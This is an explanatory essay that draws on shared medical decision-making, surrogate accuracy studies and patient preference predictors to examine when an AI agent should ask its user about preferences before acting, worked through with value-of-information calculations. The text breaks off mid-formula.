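# When an AI agent should ask what someone wants before acting, and how: lessons from shared medical decision-making

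## Why the right choice can depend on what someone values

In shared decision-making, a clinician and a patient choose a treatment together, using the clinician's knowledge of the medical evidence and the patient's priorities. The practice developed because many illnesses have more than one reasonable treatment, and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. AI systems that act for people face a similar problem, since they can either guess what a user wants or ask. Medical researchers have studied this choice for decades, and much of what they have learned is relevant to AI systems, although doctors and AI systems differ in ways that limit the comparison.

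A correct diagnosis can still lead to the wrong treatment. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the British health charity the King's Fund, describes two women who have surgery for breast cancer. Linda is 58. After her operation, a pathologist examines the tissue and finds no cancer. Staff had mixed up the results of her needle biopsy. Susan is 78 and already has heart failure. She dreads surgery, but her surgeon insists on it, and the pathologist confirms that she has cancer. Afterwards she talks to a friend of the same age who turned surgery down and took hormone therapy to slow the tumour, because she thought something else would probably kill her first. If Susan had known all her options and the evidence on them, she would have refused the mastectomy.

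Linda's hospital investigated at once, identified the staff responsible and took steps to prevent a repeat. Linda considered suing. Nobody investigated Susan's operation. Her surgeon did not know that anything had gone wrong, and Susan kept her regret to herself.

The error in Linda's case could be confirmed under a microscope, which showed that the tissue was healthy. In Susan's case, the error was that she would have chosen differently with better information, and no laboratory test can show that. Her regret would not have proved it to an outsider either, since people also regret choices they made with full information. The law of the time gave her little reason to speak up. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report by the President's Commission, a US federal body on medical ethics, explains that courts generally compensated patients for missing information only when an undisclosed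 risk had led to bodily injury. Susan's mastectomy did what her surgeon meant it to do. Mulley and colleagues call her case a preference misdiagnosis, a wrong estimate of what a patient would choose if fully informed, and they observe that doctors rarely face any consequence for one.

In both stories the patient is the principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent can learn what a principal values by inference, which means estimating it from past behaviour, records or similar people without asking, or by elicitation, which means asking. Susan's surgeon in effect relied on inference. The difference matters most in a preference-sensitive decision, one with two or more reasonable options where the best depends on what the person values. *Ethical issues with geographical variations in the provision of health care services* contrasts preference-sensitive care with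 necessary care and supply-sensitive care. Necessary care is strongly recommended by guidelines or known to be crucial to health. The volume of supply-sensitive care follows the capacity or interests of the local health system.

### Treatment as a function of two diagnoses

Most doctors, on Mulley and colleagues' account, work with a simple equation in which treatment T depends on diagnosis D:

T = f(D)

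The three propose a different one:

T = f(D_M, D_P)

D_M is the medical diagnosis, and D_P is the preference diagnosis, the doctor's inference of what the patient would choose if fully informed. The claim is that two patients with the same D_M may need different treatments because their D_P differs; nobody is meant to compute f. Linda's doctors got D_M wrong, while Susan's got D_M right but D_P wrong, and both women had an operation they did not need. D_P hardly matters for a bacterial infection that one antibiotic reliably cures, because almost any informed patient would take the drug. For a 78-year-old woman with breast cancer and a failing heart, D_P can determine which treatment is right.

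To make a preference diagnosis, a doctor has to do more than record which treatment the patient names. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter article that the same three authors drew from the report, points out that a patient who names a treatment is giving an opinion based on what they know at that moment. If a patient's firm choice seems to rest on a misunderstanding, the doctor may need to keep talking to them. But a doctor who may discount a stated wish as uninformed could end up overriding patients much as doctors always did. The article's safeguard is that when a well-informed patient makes a choice that fits their own stated priorities, the patient has made the diagnosis and the doctor has nothing left to infer.

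They also suggest that the two diagnoses matter about equally across much of modern care. They offer no measurement to support this presumption, but the equation requires only that D_P can change the answer in a large class of decisions.

### Where a patient lives

The equation describes how doctors ought to choose, but records of their decisions suggest that treatment also depends on where the patient lives. In 1938, J. Alison Glover reported tenfold differences in tonsillectomy rates within England and Wales. John Wennberg, who later led a long research programme on the subject at Dartmouth in the United States, began with Vermont, a small, largely rural state with a fairly uniform population. According to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, an account of that programme, the researchers expected to find many people receiving too little care. They found large differences between hospital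 areas in admissions, surgery and spending, and these did not appear to match the population's needs. Doctors were unsure when to use a service, and when the evidence did not clearly favour one option, their own preferences often determined the treatment.

Coronary stenting in England is a later example. Percutaneous coronary intervention opens a narrowed heart artery, usually by placing a small tube called a stent. In 2007 a large trial named COURAGE showed that, for stable disease, the procedure reduced deaths and heart attacks no more than the best drug treatment did. In 2010 the rate of the procedure for patients with stable angina, a predictable form of chest pain, still varied across 152 primary care trusts (the districts that then organised local care), from just over 10 to just under 100 per 100,000 people.

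Mulley and colleagues use such figures to argue that preference misdiagnosis is common. They list five possible sources of regional variation and set three aside as small. One is failure to deliver treatments that everyone agrees on, which make up only about 15 per cent of health spending. The other two are real differences in health and real differences in what informed patients want. Older people in Miami consume about three times as much care under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, as those in Minneapolis, and it is hard to believe that they are three times as ill or three times as fond of hospitals. That leaves an approximation:

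V_total ≈ V_beliefs + V_misdiagnosis

The first term on the right is variation from doctors' differing beliefs about what treatments do, and the second is variation from their misdiagnoses of patients' preferences. Both can grow large because unsure doctors tend to use whatever is available. The Dartmouth researchers found that use of care closely follows the local supply of beds, machines and staff.

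This is an argument by elimination, and the word "small" is justified mostly by plausibility. Two studies of preferences support it. One found little regional difference in people's wish to see specialists or have tests. The other found some regional difference in the wish for joint replacement, but far less than the gap between what patients wanted and what doctors thought they should want. The paper acknowledges that it cannot determine how the remaining variation divides between the two terms. Regional rates also can't identify which patients received the wrong treatment, because doctors in a district with an average rate of stenting may still be stenting the wrong people. The direct evidence comes from studies that compare doctors' guesses with patients' own answers, which often find wide gaps.

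### From doctors deciding to deciding together

For most of medicine's history, doctors did not think they had to find out what a patient valued. A Hippocratic text quoted by the President's Commission advises physicians to conceal most things from the patient, "revealing nothing of the patient's future or present condition". In a 1961 American survey reported in *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*, 90 per cent of responding doctors still preferred not to disclose a cancer diagnosis fully, but about twenty years later 97 per cent preferred to tell the patient.

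The courts had begun to address consent earlier. *A Modern History of Informed Consent and the Role of Key Information* starts with Anna Mohr, who agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that ear less diseased than he had expected and operated on the left one. In 1905 the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed with her that he should have obtained her consent first. *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* recounts how the phrase "informed consent" entered the common law decades later, through a judge's remark in the Salgo case that was not necessary to the ruling.

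Susan agreed to her operation, but consent gives a patient only the right to refuse. It does not oblige the doctor to learn what the patient cares about. The President's Commission, which Congress had asked to study informed consent, recognized this limitation. It concluded that ethically valid consent is a process of "shared decisionmaking", which reciting risks from a form cannot replace. It rejected both medical paternalism, where the doctor decides, and what it called patient sovereignty, where the doctor serves as a technician under the patient's orders. This was partly because medical progress increasingly gave patients a choice of several treatments, which differed in their chances of success, their side effects and their impact on ordinary life. Nobody could say which treatment was "indicated" without knowing the patient's needs and values.

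The Commission left room for delegation, as when a patient with a long and trusting relationship asks the doctor to do what the doctor thinks best. But it worried about how anyone could be sure that the patient had agreed freely and not because of the doctor's stronger position. It also doubted that courts could produce shared decisions, since judges mainly see cases that end in injury. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, date the earliest mention of the idea to this 1982 report. *Shared decision‐making for older adults with cardiovascular disease* notes that by 2010 the idea had entered US law in the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act.

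### Team talk, option talk and decision talk

Clinicians still needed a method for putting the agreed principle into practice. In 2012, Elwyn and colleagues proposed one that divided the work into three conversations. *A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) revised it.

In team talk, the first step, the clinician tells the patient that there is a choice, offers support in making it and asks about the patient's goals. A suggested opening is "Let’s work as a team to make a decision that suits you best". The 2012 version called this step choice talk and did not include goals. In option talk, the clinician compares the harms and benefits of each alternative, which should include not treating, or watching and waiting, where feasible. In decision talk, the clinician asks what matters most to the patient and helps them reach a choice that reflects it.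 If the patient wants a recommendation, the clinician should give one after checking their own understanding of the patient's priorities.

The order matters because people often change their initial preference as they learn more. Asking Susan at the outset whether she wanted surgery would have revealed her dread, which her surgeon could have attributed to ordinary fear. She could have said something that would settle D_P only after hearing that hormone therapy was a reasonable option for someone of her age and health. Clinicians don't have to follow the steps strictly in sequence, and may return to earlier steps or spread them over several visits.

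Elwyn and colleagues revised the model using comments from 19 specialists, a survey completed by 153 people, only seven of whom described themselves as patients, and a further survey of 316 practising doctors. Of those doctors, 67 per cent found the model easy to understand and 59 per cent thought it could help in practice. These figures show that the model is teachable and fairly acceptable to the people who would use it, but trials are needed to test whether patients choose better with it.

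### AI agents as decision-makers for someone else

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The actions in its data include emailing customers, trading cryptocurrency for profit and installing fixes on live web applications, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Choosing such actions can involve the same two kinds of error as choosing a treatment. A trading agent may read the market correctly and still misjudge how much its owner is prepared to lose. An agent answering a complaint may have every fact about the order right but offer a refund when the business owner would rather have kept the money and risked losing the customer.

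This parallel is an analogy that neither Mulley and colleagues nor Anthropic draws. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) comes closer. It discusses AI agents inside medicine, including systems that would ask patients about their preferences or obtain their consent, and stresses that a network of such agents acts as well as informs. But it focuses on how agents may affect the relationship between patient and doctor. Whether agents in other fields should borrow from that relationship is a separate question, and four differences bear on it.

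Agents act far more often than doctors treat patients. Anthropic analysed a random sample of 998,481 single actions, many as small as one step in editing a file. Holding the medical model's three conversations before each action would make an agent useless, so the model can apply only to a small share of what an agent does.

Many of an agent's actions can also be undone, unlike a mastectomy. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, though that still comes to about 8,000 actions in its sample. The company's own model classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to reverse, so the share may be higher in other work. Reversibility also helps only if somebody notices the mistake, and people tend not to notice preference misdiagnoses because they may never learn that a better option existed.

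A third difference is that an agent may have a long record of the user, an advantage doctors seldom have. Ranisch and Salloch describe systems that keep context across many interactions, and personal health agents that might accompany someone for life. The President's Commission complained in 1982 that specialised care often left no single professional who knew the patient well, and thirty years later Mulley and colleagues found data on patients' preferences sparse or missing. A long record may make the agent's inferences more accurate, at least for choices that resemble past ones. It is less useful for a decision the user has never faced, as in Susan's case.

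Finally, doctors work under licensing rules, malpractice law and a professional code, whereas an AI agent has no licence to lose. Ranisch and Salloch warn that when several agents contribute to a decision, patients may find no one clearly accountable if it fails. The difference is arguably smaller for preferences than for medical errors, because doctors are seldom held accountable for misjudging what a patient wanted. But a conscientious doctor may hesitate before acting on a guess, if only out of professional habit. Developers have to build that hesitation into an agent and decide which actions should trigger it.

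## How often guesses about preferences are wrong

How readily an agent should act on a guess depends partly on how often such guesses are wrong. Medical researchers have measured this by asking patients what they want and comparing their answers with guesses made by doctors, relatives and, more recently, computer programs.

### Doctors' guesses

According to *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, doctors believed that 71 per cent of patients with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7 per cent did. Doctors also believed that 96 per cent of those considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59 per cent did.

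These numbers go back to a 2010 paper by Clara Lee and others, who were developing questionnaires about breast cancer decisions, and the groups surveyed were very small. *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008) had already presented what appears to be the same survey. Fourteen health professionals and 15 breast cancer survivors answered the questions about surgery, and 27 professionals and 17 survivors answered those about adjuvant therapy, the drug treatment that follows surgery. Each respondent rated a list of facts and values by their importance to patients' decisions and then picked the three that mattered most. The percentages match these group sizes: 10 of 14 is 71 per cent, 1 of 15 (apparently one woman) is 7 per cent, 26 of 27 is 96 per cent and 10 of 17 is 59 per cent.

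Nor did the researchers draw these people at random. The *Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (2013), a manual for the finished surgery questionnaire, describes the patients as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. (The manual gives 14 patients and 15 experts, the reverse of the 2008 figures, but no whole number of people out of 15 makes 71 per cent.)

The arithmetic also suggests that 71 per cent is the share of professionals who put keeping the breast in their own top three, not their estimate of how many patients would. A surgeon could think it one of the three main issues for patients in general and still expect half of them to leave it out. The two groups plainly disagreed, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few people. But we can't tell from the survey how wrong a doctor would be about a particular patient.

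Later surveys by the same research group make the gaps look smaller. The earlier result of 1 woman in 15 was also imprecise, since even in a random sample it would be compatible with a true share of up to about 32 per cent. *Measuring decision quality* (Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues, 2012) reports replies from 440 patients at four American cancer centres. Keeping the breast was a top-three goal for at least 30 per cent of them, as were all but one of the other goals on the list. A companion paper on chemotherapy with the same main title (Lee, Wetschler and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 352 patients. Living as long as possible was a top-three goal for 92 per cent of those who had had chemotherapy and 84 per cent of those who had not, close to the professionals' 96 per cent. Neither comparison is like for like, because the lists of goals had changed. The women were also recalling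 their goals from about two and a half years earlier, and some may have adjusted them to suit the treatment they had received.

The 2008 survey still supports a more modest finding. Professionals and patients differed on 10 of the 27 values they rated across surgery, breast reconstruction and adjuvant therapy. Professionals overrated how much patients cared about looking natural naked after reconstruction, which 71 per cent of professionals and 46 per cent of patients called very or extremely important. They underrated the wish to avoid wearing a prosthesis, which 28 per cent of professionals and 77 per cent of patients rated that highly. Because professionals erred in both directions, a doctor can't correct for these errors with a rule such as "patients care less about appearance than I think".

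Mulley and colleagues still want doctors to start from data. They propose that a doctor form a provisional preference diagnosis before the conversation, based on what similar patients have said or chosen, and then refine it by talking to the patient, who may not be average. This is sensible, but the 7 per cent figure, which they give as an example of the data a doctor might use, rests on one woman's answer.

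Many doctors in this field seem to have guessed what patients wanted without asking them. In the later study by Lee and colleagues, only 43 per cent of the chemotherapy patients surveyed remembered a doctor asking whether they wanted the treatment. Among women with stage I cancer, for most of whom the guidelines leave the choice open, age and the tumour's hormone receptor status predicted who had chemotherapy, but the women's goals were of little use in predicting it. Doctors may have ignored those goals, or the goals may have predicted little because nearly all the women gave the highest marks to living longer and avoiding a recurrence.

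### Relatives' guesses

Relatives ought to do better, since they know the patient. When a patient loses the capacity to decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, who decides for them. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should make the choice the patient would have made.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. Across 16 studies, with 151 hypothetical scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. In a typical scenario, the patient imagined being in a coma after a stroke, dependent on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and said whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stopped.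 The surrogate separately predicted the patient's answer.

Surrogates chosen by patients guessed the patients' preferences no more accurately than those whom state law would appoint by family relationship. Earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy either. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

More than 90 per cent of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life, so the 68 per cent accuracy rate may not apply to less serious choices. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the rate overstates how accurate surrogates would be in a real emergency, when they would have to absorb medical facts under great stress. The patients were also responding to imagined situations, and nobody can check what they would have wanted once they were actually in a coma.

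### Agreement that chance would produce

A score of 68 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how patients' answers were distributed. A surrogate who knows nothing about the patient will be right about half the time if half of all patients want the treatment, but can score above 90 per cent by always answering yes if nearly all of them want it.

For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom was there for a stroke, and the person who had come with each of them. The patient and the companion, who acted as surrogate, separately considered four hypothetical strokes. In one, the choice was between no treatment and tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. Both said yes to the drug in 95.5 per cent of pairs and both said no in 0.5 per cent, so the surrogates were right in 96 per cent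 of cases. In 2 per cent only the patient said yes, and in another 2 per cent only the surrogate did.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects such a score for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.96. The term p_e is the agreement to expect if patients and surrogates had answered independently, each group saying yes as often as it actually did. Both groups said yes 97.5 per cent of the time (95.5 plus 2), so two unconnected answers would both be yes with probability 0.975 × 0.975 and both be no with probability 0.025 × 0.025. Added together, these give 0.95125. Then

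κ = (0.96 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) ≈ 0.18

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Almost all of the 96 per cent came from the drug's popularity. Five patients in the study would have refused it, and only one of their surrogates knew.

Bryant and colleagues also published counts for the other scenarios, so the same check is possible there. Two of those scenarios involved joining a clinical trial. In the standard trial, patients had an even chance of getting either treatment. In the adaptive trial, the odds shifted towards whichever treatment was doing better.

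| Choice | Surrogates right | Right if always guessing the majority answer | Kappa | Patients in the minority whose surrogates guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 2 of 19 |
| tPA or a standard trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 9 of 43 |
| tPA or an adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 41 of 84 |

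In every row, someone who had never met the patients could have predicted their preferences more accurately than the surrogates who came to hospital with them, just by giving the most common answer each time. The surrogates were least accurate for patients who wanted something unusual, which is where accuracy mattered most.

Bryant and colleagues interpret their results more favorably, concluding that surrogates predict preferences for standard stroke treatment well. They note that kappa tends to fall very low when almost everyone gives the same answer (the "kappa paradox"), and they prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that treats chance agreement as rare in such cases. For the first scenario, AC1 puts p_e at 2 × 0.975 × 0.025, or about 0.05, which yields a score of 0.96. They also have reason to distrust the exact kappa, since it depends on five refusals, and one more correct guess among them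 would have raised it to about 0.35.

AC1 roughly indicates how many patients will get the treatment they would have picked, while kappa is more informative about whether the surrogate can tell one patient from another. Similarly, an AI agent whose guesses about users are right 96 per cent of the time may be good at recognising what each user wants, or it may have learned only what most people want, in which case the high average gives little protection to a user with unusual wishes.

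The surrogates' confidence also gave little warning of their errors. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their certainty at 8.4 on average for the first scenario and 7.5 for the adaptive trial, while their accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 49 per cent. Bryant and colleagues note that certainty fell along with accuracy. But a doctor who heard "seven or eight out of ten" would not have suspected that the surrogates were right only about half the time. The surrogates were fairly young and well educated, they were answering hypothetical questions, and they had no option to say that they were undecided.

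### A rule that matches the family

Always guessing the majority answer has an unfair advantage in that table, because the majority is worked out from the same answers it is used to predict. Shalowitz and colleagues had tested a rule without this advantage. They based it on published surveys of the American public, one of which found that 75 per cent of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that the patient would refuse it.

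The rule uses no information about the individual, yet it was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, while surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4 per cent. Both figures exceed 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios suited to the comparison were easier, covering familiar subjects such as coma and resuscitation.

The family's knowledge can still be useful when the rule and relatives score equally. The rule is wrong about every patient whose wishes differ from the common pattern, and some of those patients may have relatives who would have guessed correctly. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that one option is to give surrogates the prediction as an aid. They also expected a rule refined with data on age, religion and other characteristics to be more accurate than relatives.

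### Predictions by machine

No one built such a predictor with machine learning until 2025. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a proof of concept based on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of ageing. Its accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, about the same as that of human surrogates.

Language models can also predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones, without anyone building a statistical model for the purpose. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, simulated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long-term, limits on health, and cost. GPT-4 was given a patient's answers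 to 28 of the questions and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5 per cent of the time when the 28 questions were the same for every patient, and 69.9 per cent when they were chosen at random.

GPT-4 did much worse with fewer sample questions. It was right 53 per cent of the time after five, barely better than chance, and 64 per cent after ten. Further questions added little. It was more accurate when the two treatments differed sharply, but those are the cases where a person guessing would need the least help.

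Cheng and colleagues describe this accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but the two tests have little in common. Surrogates were mostly predicting answers about life support, where one answer is often far more popular, and they had not seen 28 of the patient's earlier decisions on the same subject. Synthetic patients are also probably easier to predict than real ones, because they don't misread questions or change their minds halfway through.

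A second experiment looks more favourable. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, simulated 605 people choosing between donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work and how long the patient would wait. GPT-4 predicted another of a person's choices with 75.5 per cent accuracy from one earlier choice, and with 80.0 per cent accuracy from five. Most of that 75.5 per cent probably came from tastes that the patients shared, such as wanting a kidney that lasts, because one choice between two kidneys can't reveal much about a person. The four extra choices added only 4.5 points. GPT-4's stated confidence, between 75 and 80 on a scale of 100, was close to its accuracy on average. But to decide when to ask, an agent would also need its confidence to drop in the particular cases where it was wrong.

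*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) shows that predictions based only on shared tastes can be fairly accurate. It re-examines an experiment in which Toubia and others built language-model stand-ins for survey participants from records of their earlier answers. The stand-ins' accuracy seemed good compared with retest accuracy, the rate at which participants repeat their own answers when asked again. Retest accuracy is a reasonable yardstick because a program can't be expected to predict people's answers better than they repeat them. But guessing the average answer to each question for every participant achieved 92.6 per cent of retest accuracy, while the language model achieved 89.0 per cent.

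A better test is whether predictions vary with the differences between people. Guessing the average fails this test because it gives the same prediction for everyone. Kappa makes much the same correction for surrogates by discounting the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters for any company that advertises an assistant as knowing its user.

A model may fail to use information that distinguishes one person's preferences from another's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well language models could predict individuals' moral judgments about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Showing a model 20 of a person's decisions brought little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network, fitted separately to each person's 20 decisions, predicted the rest with 76 to 82 per cent accuracy, depending on whether the task allowed for indecision. So 20 examples were enough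 to learn from, but the language models used them poorly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may learn more from the same examples, though they can't recover information the examples don't contain.

### Whether an accurate prediction would be enough

Suppose that a program could predict patients' choices better than their families do. Ethicists disagree about whether doctors should then rely on it.

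Shalowitz and colleagues imagined a doctor treating a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. The doctor would enter these characteristics into a computer and learn what share of similar men would want antibiotics. Wendler, one of those colleagues, later developed the idea with Annette Rid as the Patient Preference Predictor. Critics objected that even a correct prediction would fail to respect the patient, because it would be based on what other people of his age and background want rather than on his own reasons.

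In 2024 a group that included Rid and Wendler proposed the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to answer this objection. Developers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on material by or about one patient, such as emails, posts and medical records, to predict what that patient would choose. The proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to these responses and to later critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

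One technical criticism is that language models can give different answers to the same question depending on its wording or even its politeness. A relative whose view on life support changed with the phrasing would not be a trustworthy surrogate. Earp and colleagues accept the problem but reply that framing affects people too, and that only testing can show how the two compare. They are encouraged by the Swiss predictor, which two of their critics helped to build. They also cite a study in which a language model predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to the consistency of the people's own answers over two weeks. The average-answer result is a reason for caution about such comparisons. The model in that study also worked from interviews, so the participants had already answered many questions.

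Testing a P4 on the patients it is meant for would be harder. The patient can't confirm the prediction and may die if doctors withhold treatment. Illness may change the views of those who recover, so what they say later doesn't prove what they wanted earlier. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the P4's predictions with competent people's answers about hypothetical situations, as researchers already do with surrogates' predictions. They consider this the best available approximation, and the accuracy of human surrogates is uncertain for the same reasons.

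Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalisation fails to achieve its own aim. If the patient's records contain evidence of what they would want in this situation, the family and doctors should read it themselves, because fine-tuning strips away the date, audience and tone, and gives a joke as much weight as a considered statement. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still answer, using patterns in its general training data, perhaps in a voice that sounds like the patient's. A grieving family might well mistake this population-level guess for the patient's own view.

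Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. For most of her life she belonged to a church that condemns withdrawing life support. Recently she confided doubts to a close friend, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, which would find Alice's statements on both sides and show them word for word, with dates and sources, for her family and doctors to weigh. Marchegiani concedes that this would expose more private material than a P4 and could leave a family undecided.

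The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. Evidence about a person often falls between a clear statement and nothing. Someone who never mentioned life support may have written for years about independence, pain, faith and children, and a good model might combine these hints more accurately than a tired relative with a list of quotations. Marchegiani would reply that such a prediction isn't based on anything the patient decided about treatment. That disagreement is about ethics, so better accuracy won't settle it. The average-answer result supports the second half, because a model can look accurate about individuals while mostly repeating what is common.

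Marco Annoni, another critic Marchegiani discusses, goes further and argues that autonomy requires taking part in the decision, so an accurate prediction can lead to the right treatment without respecting the patient's autonomy. The patient must have expressed the preference in an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive, a document that sets out treatment wishes for a time when the person can't state them. Earp and colleagues respond that a P4 draws on the patient's own recorded words and so stays connected to the patient's values. Annoni is not persuaded, because a remark in an old message reveals an attitude but isn't yet a decision. If Annoni is right, the objection also applies to Marchegiani's search tool, except when it finds a real decision, such as a long exchange in which someone resolves to become an organ donor.

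The two sides are closest to agreeing on what to do before a patient loses capacity. Funer and Hempeler (2026) accept that predictors might help when no guidance exists, but call for more investment in digital tools that help people plan their care and complete advance directives. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct or approve. A wrong guess would do much less harm in a draft, because the one person able to recognise it would see it first.

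This dispute concerns patients who can no longer say what they want. An AI agent can usually ask its user, so the strongest argument for relying on a prediction doesn't apply, although asking takes the user's time. Marchegiani's retriever would also be easier to use with someone who can reply. For example, if an agent booking a trip found a three-year-old email in which its user swore never to take another overnight flight, it could show the user the email and ask whether they still feel that way.

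## Deciding whether to ask or act

An agent can't ask its user about every action, and some of its guesses will be wrong, so it needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

The agent should first establish whether the decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that there are at least two reasonable options and their ranking depends on what the person values. If it isn't, asking about preferences adds nothing. Suppose an airline sells the same seat on the same conditions through two websites, and one charges £40 more. Practically every traveller wants the lower price, so the agent can buy the cheaper ticket without asking. It may still lack a fact, such as the date of travel, but it can often find facts in a calendar or a message. Most of the single actions that Anthropic sampled probably involve no real choice between values either.

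This test depends on the agent having a complete list of options. A surgeon who sees an operation as the only reasonable treatment for breast cancer will find nothing to ask about. An agent that has thought of only one itinerary is in the same position, so it has to look for alternatives before concluding that there is no choice to make.

### What an answer is worth

When the options do depend on values, the agent has to weigh the benefit of an answer against the trouble of getting it. Decision theorists worked out a measure for this in the 1960s. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before acting:

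VoI = E_y[ max_a E[U(a, θ) | y] ] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

Here a is an action, θ is what the person wants, U(a, θ) is how good action a is for someone who wants θ, and y is the answer to the question. The first term is the expected value of the best action after each possible answer, averaged over the answers according to their probability. The second term is the expected value of the best action without asking. The agent should ask if the difference is greater than the value lost by asking.

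Suppose an agent has to buy a plane ticket. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the traveller wanting the cheap fixed ticket, which nobody can change or refund, and 0.2 to the traveller wanting the flexible one. The tickets have these values for the two types of traveller:

| Ticket | Traveller wants the cheap ticket | Traveller wants flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, fixed | 10 | −30 |
| Flexible | 4 | 8 |

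If the agent acts now, its expected results are

cheap: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

flexible: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8

so it should buy the flexible ticket, even though the traveller probably wants the other one. If it asks first, it can buy each type of traveller the right ticket:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6

The answer is therefore worth 9.6 − 4.8 = 4.8. If asking subtracts 1 on the same scale, the agent should ask.

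Suppose instead that the airline lets passengers change the cheap ticket for a small fee, so that a mistake still leaves the traveller with a value of 6. Buying the cheap ticket at once then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and the answer is worth only 0.4. The agent is as unsure about the traveller as before, but it should buy the ticket without asking because a wrong guess now does little harm.

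An agent can often decide whether to ask without knowing exactly how bad the wrong ticket would be for the traveller, the −30 used above. That number is hard for the agent to know because it depends on the traveller's preferences, which the agent is unsure of. But if the other numbers stay the same and asking reduces the value by 1, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistaken cheap ticket would leave the traveller with a value below 3. The agent doesn't have to know whether the loss would be 30 or 300. Beyond a certain point, a bigger loss doesn't even make the answer more valuable, because the agent would buy the flexible ticket anyway if it couldn't ask.

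A wrong probability does more damage. Suppose the agent assigns 0.98 to the traveller wanting the cheap fixed ticket, when the true figure for such travellers is still 0.8. It calculates that buying the cheap ticket now yields 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−30) = 9.2, and that asking first yields 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 8 = 9.96. It therefore values the answer at 0.76, less than the 1 it would lose by asking, and buys the cheap ticket. Over many such travellers it averages 2, while asking would have averaged 9.6 − 1 = 8.6. An agent that had the right probability but could never ask would have averaged 4.8 by choosing the flexible ticket.

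The overconfident agent calculates correctly from a wrong probability, so calculating more carefully won't reveal its mistake. Somebody has to compare its past guesses with what users turned out to want. This is difficult if the agent asks only when it is unsure, because it then gets no answers in the cases where it is sure but wrong. A developer could have it ask occasionally when it sees no need to, and count how often the answer differs from its guess. A similar check would have helped the overconfident surrogates in the Michigan stroke study.

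The formula also values an answer only for its effect on the result. If nearly all patients want a drug, a doctor might calculate that asking the next patient is barely worth the delay. Annoni's objection to predicting patients' choices applies here too, and outside emergencies, consent law generally requires the doctor to ask anyway. Similarly, a low value of information is a reason for an agent to skip a question about taste, but not permission to do something the user never authorised.

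### Rules that look only at uncertainty

A simpler rule would be for the agent to act once its confidence passes some fixed level, such as 90 per cent, and otherwise ask. The two versions of the cheap ticket show why no single level works. Let p be the probability that the traveller wants the cheap ticket, and suppose p is high enough that the agent would buy it if it couldn't ask. The answer then has a value of

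38 × (1 − p) if the ticket is fixed

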